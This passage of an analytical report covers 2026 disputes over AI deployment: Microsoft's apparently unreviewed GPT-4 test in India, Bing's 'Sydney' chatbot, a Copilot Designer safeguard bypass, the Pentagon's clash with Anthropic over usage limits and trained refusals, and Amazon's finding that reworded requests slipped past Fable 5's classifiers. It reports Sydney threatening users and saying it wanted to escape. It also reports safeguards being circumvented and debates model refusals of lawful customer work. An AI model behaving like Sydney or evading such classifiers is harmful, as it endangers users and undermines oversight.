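A developer can stop serving a customer without winning any of these arguments. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can refuse anyone access to a model it runs itself, and OpenAI shut out FoloToy and the Phillips developer without going to court. The standard terms give customers some protection. OpenAI promises to provide the service for an agreed period, and Anthropic must give 30 days' notice if it ends a contract without a reason. But both may suspend a customer for breaking the usage policy, and a customer that has broken it has little to sue over. A developer that cut off a customer without grounds in the contract would itself be in breach, so both sides have reason to fight over the exact wording of the permitted uses.

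"Mirage" is therefore too strong for hosted models. It fits open weights and outputs that have already left the developer's servers, and it may fit claims for damages. But cutting off access doesn't help anyone already harmed, and the developer can do it only if it knows about the breach and controls the account. In the Azure case, OpenAI apparently neither knew about the breach nor controlled the account.

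The developer also has to be willing to enforce its terms. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce terms that protect them from competitors long before terms that protect the public, because only the first kind makes them money. OpenAI did suspend a company that makes $99 toy bears, but it gave up very little revenue by doing so.

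## Did Microsoft release GPT-4 without the agreed safety review?

OpenAI could suspend a toy company with little harm to itself, but Microsoft ran OpenAI's servers, had invested billions in it and held a licence to its models. The two firms' joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was responsible for reviewing new models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India. Former OpenAI employees and directors say it did this without the DSB's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test used any OpenAI model, but later admitted it had used GPT-4.

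Microsoft very probably did release GPT-4 without the agreed safety review in a limited test. However, it maintains that GPT-4 had passed a review by the time the new Bing launched publicly in February 2023.

### What the Deployment Safety Board was

Most of what the public knows about the DSB comes from a document Microsoft (2023) prepared for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. The companies established the board's processes in 2021. They also agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Putting an OpenAI model into Bing would normally count as downstream deployment, so the process appears to have covered Microsoft's products as well as OpenAI's.

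Employees of the two firms prepared detailed files for each review, recording the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The evidence could include adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then did a second review alone, of the model inside a product, where it could add filters and check whether they worked. Microsoft said GPT-4 had been through the joint process but did not give the date, which turned out to be the crucial detail.

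Neither company has published the DSB's thresholds, members or voting rules. Outsiders don't know what happened when the two firms disagreed, or whether a refusal by the board bound either of them. If it did not, the board was only advisory. Its ownership is also a little unclear. Microsoft describes it as joint, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes it as OpenAI's own.

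A book on OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, offers one useful clue about the joint committee's powers. According to a summary of an excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's nonprofit board in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later learned that it had approved only one. So the committee could apparently approve one change to a model without approving others. It is unclear from the summary whether the committee had rejected the other two or not yet considered them, and whether OpenAI shipped them anyway.

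### The test in India

Microsoft staff began exploring GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and worked with OpenAI to provoke harmful answers from it, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, made the allegation about India that June in a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed that a new version of Bing being tested in India contained GPT-4, and Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. By his account, the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

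A Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed all of this. He told the Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. The word "predecessor" is odd, since Microsoft had written only months earlier that the DSB's processes dated from 2021 and that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4. The board may have changed its form or name.

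The denial hurt Kokotajlo's credibility somewhat. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft had denied it.

Microsoft has since reversed itself. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. The article summarises an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article, but its account is second-hand, so the timing is less certain than the reversal.

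The claim that Microsoft used GPT-4 without approval is separate from the claim that it used GPT-4 at all. It comes mainly from people at OpenAI, some of whom may have heard it from one another. But Hagey's book, The New Yorker and sworn testimony in 2026 all support it, and Microsoft does not appear to have contradicted it since giving up its original denial. If Microsoft had the board's approval, it would have had good reason to say so.

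### What users in India saw

On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found them similar to what users of the new Bing encountered three months later. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the post, said the Microsoft representative answering it had "no idea what's going on".

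Nobody has shown which model answered Gupta, so the complaint doesn't establish how GPT-4 behaved in India, although it is often used as evidence of that. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing in India since late 2020. Several models may have been running under that name.

### A skipped step, and perhaps an override

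Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. But this is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account, in which the safety board learned of the test only afterwards, and with Madhyamam's own statement that OpenAI's leadership was not told at the time. Perhaps a few OpenAI employees knew and objected, or perhaps the advice concerned the February launch of the new Bing, before which OpenAI reportedly did urge caution. It is safer to conclude that Microsoft skipped a step both firms had agreed on than that it overrode OpenAI's objection.

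Microsoft could have argued that a small trial was neither a "release" nor a "deployment", but this reading is weak for a model that nobody outside the two firms had used. The people in the trial were members of the public, and a review is meant to find out what a model might do to them before they use it. Still, technology companies constantly test features on a small share of their users, and a review board that had to approve every trial would have little time for anything else. Outsiders cannot dismiss Microsoft's possible argument without seeing the DSB's rules.

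OpenAI probably had no technical way to prevent the test. A few Microsoft teams had access to the weights of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Lokmat Times summarised in 2023, and Microsoft owned the servers. The DSB therefore depended on Microsoft to submit the model for review. No public evidence suggests that Microsoft was penalised for failing to do so. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft was about to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, which may partly explain the lack of response.

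### The testimony in 2026

The episode came up again in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and his lawyers used lapses in safety procedure as evidence.

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, until the company disbanded it in 2024. She testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the DSB had evaluated it. She didn't think this model posed a great risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", TechCrunch reports.

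Her argument is a good one even if the test harmed nobody. A review has to happen before anyone is sure that a model is safe, and a firm that skips it because the model seems harmless is making the board's decision itself. Still, the DSB's review in 2022 might not have caught much. In her deposition, Toner said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Her description implies that the early reviews were fairly rough.

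The former directors were more troubled by what Altman had failed to tell them. Tasha McCauley learned of the India test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam. She testified that the nonprofit board's main way of overseeing the business was "being called into question", because directors could not trust the information they received. Toner testified that directors were routinely not told about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). TechCrunch counts the India test among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

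In principle, the nonprofit board had more authority over OpenAI than the DSB did, but it had not heard of the test. If it had, it could have instructed the company to protest to Microsoft, or to withhold the next model where the licence allowed.

These witnesses know OpenAI's internal affairs first-hand, but McCauley and Toner had voted to remove Altman, and Musk's lawyers chose which parts of the story to present. Under cross-examination, Campbell said that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to keep their client out of the argument. According to Lopatto, they kept asking witnesses some version of "And Microsoft wasn't there?"

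The court never ruled on whether Microsoft had bypassed the DSB, so the outcome neither confirms nor undermines what Campbell said about India. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

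### A different model, and OpenAI's own conduct

In a video deposition, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared another model to skip the safety board's review. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026).

The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, about a year after the India test. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer about this. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. He replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.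 He was assuming that Molo's account was true, so his answer is not evidence for it.

Some coverage has confused Microsoft's India test with the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. According to a report reposted by Sarkariforms, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". The dates make that very unlikely, and the confusion shifts the blame. Microsoft ran the India test, but the GPT-4 Turbo allegation is that OpenAI's own chief executive gave a false reason for skipping the review. Nobody has accused Microsoft of any part in that. If Murati is right, OpenAI was in a weak position to criticize Microsoft over procedure.

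### The new Bing

Microsoft launched its new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. It did not reveal until mid-March that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for the previous five weeks, according to Fortune (2023).

The Wall Street Journal reported later that year that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down, warning that putting its early model into Bing might produce "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. In *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, Roach judged that the warning had proved correct. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married.

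Microsoft responded within days by limiting conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports. Microsoft explained that long sessions could produce answers that were repetitive or did not match its intended tone. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that the further a user teased the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it moved from reality, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft gradually relaxed the limit as it refined the system.

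The crude limit worked reasonably well, and Microsoft could impose it without asking OpenAI. The model might also have needed more training before launch. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* infers that Bing used a version of GPT-4 without the training from human feedback that OpenAI had by then given its own version. This training teaches a model when to refuse requests and helps keep its tone steady. Neither firm has confirmed the inference, but if it is right, Microsoft launched without one of OpenAI's main safeguards and relied on its own filters and standing instructions instead.

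Microsoft defended the launch as a way to learn. Scott said that conversations like Roose's "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing, had made a similar case to Axios that month. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying, "You have to get it out and test it with people."

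Microsoft's defence that it was learning from the public has some merit, since no team of testers can reproduce millions of conversations. Microsoft had also put Bing through several rounds of testing and used a waiting list to limit how many people would meet problems it had missed. But the defence is a poor one because Microsoft overlooked what the public had already reported. It had already tested a chatbot on the public in India, and Gupta's complaint about much the same behaviour had been on its own forum since November. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian trial or what it had learned there.

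If the Journal's report is accurate, Microsoft went against OpenAI's advice in February 2023, but there is no evidence that it broke an agreement. According to Shaw, the safety board's predecessor had approved the technology, which could be true even if people at OpenAI still had doubts about the product. Microsoft had the right to put OpenAI's models into Bing, and no known term required it to wait if OpenAI had concerns.

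### Copilot Designer

At the end of 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, struggled to find out which company would deal with a safety problem he was trying to report. He had been testing Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, and believed he had found a way around its safeguards that let users create violent and sexual images. He reported this inside Microsoft, which directed him to OpenAI.

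Jones said OpenAI did not reply to him. In mid-December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3, and took it down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. OpenAI then said it had investigated his report promptly and found that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft made a similar statement about its own products.

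In March, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan at the FTC. He said he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to take Copilot Designer off the market until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. CNBC tried the tool and got disturbing images from ordinary prompts, including images of demons and violence from prompts about abortion.

Jones's case was one of unclear responsibility, not of a skipped review or an override. Sending him to OpenAI made sense if the fault was in DALL-E 3, which only OpenAI could retrain. But Microsoft had chosen to sell the product, controlled the filters around the model, and could withdraw the tool at any time. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had produced the images.

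## What happened when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on use?

OpenAI raised any doubts about Microsoft's releases in private and kept supplying models, but Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense became public and reached two federal courts. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the Pentagon announced that it would label the company a national security risk, though the two sides kept negotiating into early March. The courts have disagreed about whether the label was lawful, and neither has ordered Anthropic to drop its limits or the Pentagon to accept them.

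### Claude on classified networks

Many of the facts come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Anthropic was the first AI lab allowed on the department's classified networks.

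The military mostly used Claude through other companies. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on Anthropic's partners' platforms. The main platform was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). The article cites a Washington Post report that Claude identified and ranked targets in Iran, helping American forces strike more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours of their campaign.

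Anthropic's ordinary usage policy bans targeting software, but its partners at the Pentagon had accepted a looser one. The looser policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans. Once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". In practice, Anthropic had about as much control as a developer that has published its model's weights.

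Anthropic would have had trouble policing its ban on autonomous weapons even with access to the prompts. The ban apparently allowed a system that ranks targets for an officer to approve, but not one that attacks without approval. If officers approve a thousand targets in a day, the difference between the two depends on how carefully they look at each target, which the text of a prompt doesn't show. Palantir might know more, but it has little reason to tell Anthropic because the Pentagon is its customer.

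### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy, ordering officials in a memo to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his instructions.

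The memo covers only the Pentagon. Civilian agencies could still buy AI on a developer's terms that spring, since OpenAI's April 2026 agreement for US government buyers required them to follow OpenAI's policies.

### Why the Pentagon refused the limits

The Pentagon's basic argument was about who has the authority to decide. Congress makes the laws that govern the military, and elected leaders and their appointees decide how it fights within those laws. A supplier that forbids a lawful use adds a rule that no voter approved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted part of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

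The limits also posed a practical problem. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for the company to answer.

The Pentagon also worried that a supplier that objected to a military operation could, in theory, train its objections into the next version of its model without telling anyone. Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot inspect them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. The government never produced evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to alter a model in this way.

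The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made a better version of this argument. It said that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is true, but it is also true of every other developer whose models the Pentagon might buy, so it supports keeping several suppliers more than blacklisting one.

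### Why Anthropic refused to drop them

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei told Michael in a January email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. A developer usually knows more than others do about how its model fails. But the Pentagon and the cloud companies also test each Claude model before deployment, using prompts that imitate real tasks, so the Pentagon could reply that it can judge reliability itself. This argument for the ban would also no longer apply once the models became reliable enough.

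Anthropic argued that limiting surveillance to "lawful" uses does not rule out enough. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose the law lets an analyst look up one person's movements in a commercial database. If each search took an afternoon, few people would worry about abuse on a national scale. A model could run that search on every adult in the country overnight, and each search might be just as legal. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic with a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT (2026)).

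Congress is the proper body to close such a gap, and a clause in Anthropic's contracts covers only Anthropic's models. Still, a company doesn't have to sell its product for a purpose it considers dangerous while waiting for Congress to act. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, either side could have conceded without losing much in the short run. But the Pentagon could later change its plans without telling Anthropic, and it did not want other suppliers to ask for bans of their own.

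### Ten days in February and March

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the Pentagon needs a model the first implies is too dangerous to use.

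Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

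The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. It was the first such designation applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On March 4 Michael emailed Anthropic about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They reached no agreement, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

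Michael's memo also mentioned a recent military operation. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor that supported it. The court record does not show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody identified any attempt to stop the work. The Pentagon still counted the question as evidence against the company. A developer that sells through an intermediary has few other ways to learn how a customer uses its model, and after this episode its staff may hesitate to ask.

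### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws. The table lists the four measures it challenged.

| Measure | Effect | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's order of the same day | Military contractors may do no business at all with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful by Lin |
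| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Struck down by Lin |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit; rehearing requested |

Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest to decide because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers had also said that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system. That restriction is much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

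### What Lin decided

Lin suspended the first three measures on March 26 with a preliminary injunction and ruled against them on August 27. Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin did not believe this, because for two years the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions and granted it high clearances.

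The government's account of the danger also changed. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not access a deployed model, he discussed only the risk from future updates. Meanwhile, the government was talking to Anthropic about using its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports. Lin found these dealings hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

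Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them beforehand. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules require it to come from the under secretary for intelligence, and that Hegseth had failed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered.

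Lin did not rule on whether Anthropic's limits were wise or whether a supplier may impose them on the military. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could lawfully have dropped Anthropic as a vendor because of the same two clauses.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

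The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One such case may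 be from 2025, when Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because they were using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This can be reconciled with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot shut Claude down. Trained refusals stay with the model wherever it is deployed, so Claude could decline a task in the middle of an operation without any action by Anthropic. On this view, the developer can influence the model through training but not after delivering it.

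The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions, and that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The two courts disagree on these points. Lin has better evidence on the motive for the broad bans, since Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in their posts. The majority has a stronger case on the narrower designation, because an army can have a good reason to avoid a model that might refuse an order.

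ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment points out, but it used a rarely invoked security law instead. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly states its limits could receive the same label as one that hides a back door.

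On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

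Observers expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling as well, but that ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit issued its decision. So civilian agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may do business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

### The terms rival labs accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman said that the department shared OpenAI's principles on human oversight of weapons and its opposition to mass surveillance. The two developers' stated aims were therefore nearly the same, but they differed over whether to prohibit uses that the law permits. If officials followed Hegseth's memo, OpenAI's contract allows any lawful use, and the shared principles restrain the Pentagon only while it continues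 to hold them.

OpenAI also relied on technical arrangements, including a "safety layer" that it had reportedly agreed on with the Pentagon. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked to The Information, Amodei called this layer "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

The idea behind such a layer is reasonable. If a model runs only in the cloud, nobody can install it on a drone that has to work without a connection. If the developer also maintains the filters around it, the developer can block some requests itself, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

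This approach has limits. A model in a data centre can still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon. A filter can detect a request to match two lists of names, but not whether the lists belong to a terrorism case or cover half of Ohio's population. And if a filter blocks something lawful, a customer with a right to "any lawful use" can demand that the developer loosen it. How well OpenAI's safeguards work therefore depends on whether the company may keep a filter that the Pentagon dislikes, and whether its staff can see enough classified work to know when the filter fails.

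The Pentagon's willingness to accept filters controlled by OpenAI also weakens its case against Anthropic. Michael warned in his memo that a supplier could interfere with a model during an operation, and these filters would give OpenAI more power to do that than Anthropic ever had.

Less is known about the terms for Google and Musk's xAI. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, though he was trying to win a negotiation at the time. The Pentagon has since reportedly cleared xAI's models for classified systems. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Records that The Intercept sued to obtain show OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all working closely with the military (Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand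 With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

### What Anthropic could enforce against a state

Anthropic's contract gave it little power to stop uses of Claude it had forbidden. It could not see such uses, and its agreement was often with a contractor, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone with reason to keep quiet. It could then have complained or sued, but the classified model would have kept running in the meantime.

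The refusals trained into the model were somewhat stronger because they needed no monitoring. But they are imprecise, and the Pentagon, which tests each model before accepting it, could reject one that refused too much.

Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on the new terms, and it did, so the Pentagon did not get Claude for "all lawful uses". For a while, this may have come close to the veto Hegseth complained of, because the military was relying on Claude during a war and could not replace it quickly. But by September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Because other developers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic could keep only its own model out of autonomous weapons, not AI in general.

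A private customer that dislikes a developer's terms can buy elsewhere, but a state can also punish the developer or try to compel it. Lin drew this distinction when she found that the government had gone beyond its rights as a buyer and used its powers as a sovereign. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Pentagon can force a developer to hand over a model without its usual limits.

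The punishment was out of proportion to the contract, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic could afford to fight two lawsuits and keep its limits, but a smaller developer would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

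## What happened when Amazon reported a flaw in Anthropic's model?

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that Amazon's researchers could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The next day, three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department forced the company's newest models off the market. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, although Amazon had no known right to block a release.

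### The release on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and AWS began selling it through Bedrock the same day. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from answering requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

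Before the launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

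The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, to which Anthropic then added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, so Amazon's report may have given officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted.

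### Amazon's finding and Jassy's call

Amazon's researchers found that they could get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards were supposed to keep it from looking for by rewording their requests. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Accounts of how the finding reached the government differ. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, not only Anthropic's.

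Axios describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon phoned officials that night to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks", which is consistent with the Politico account but doesn't confirm it.

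### The directive of June 12

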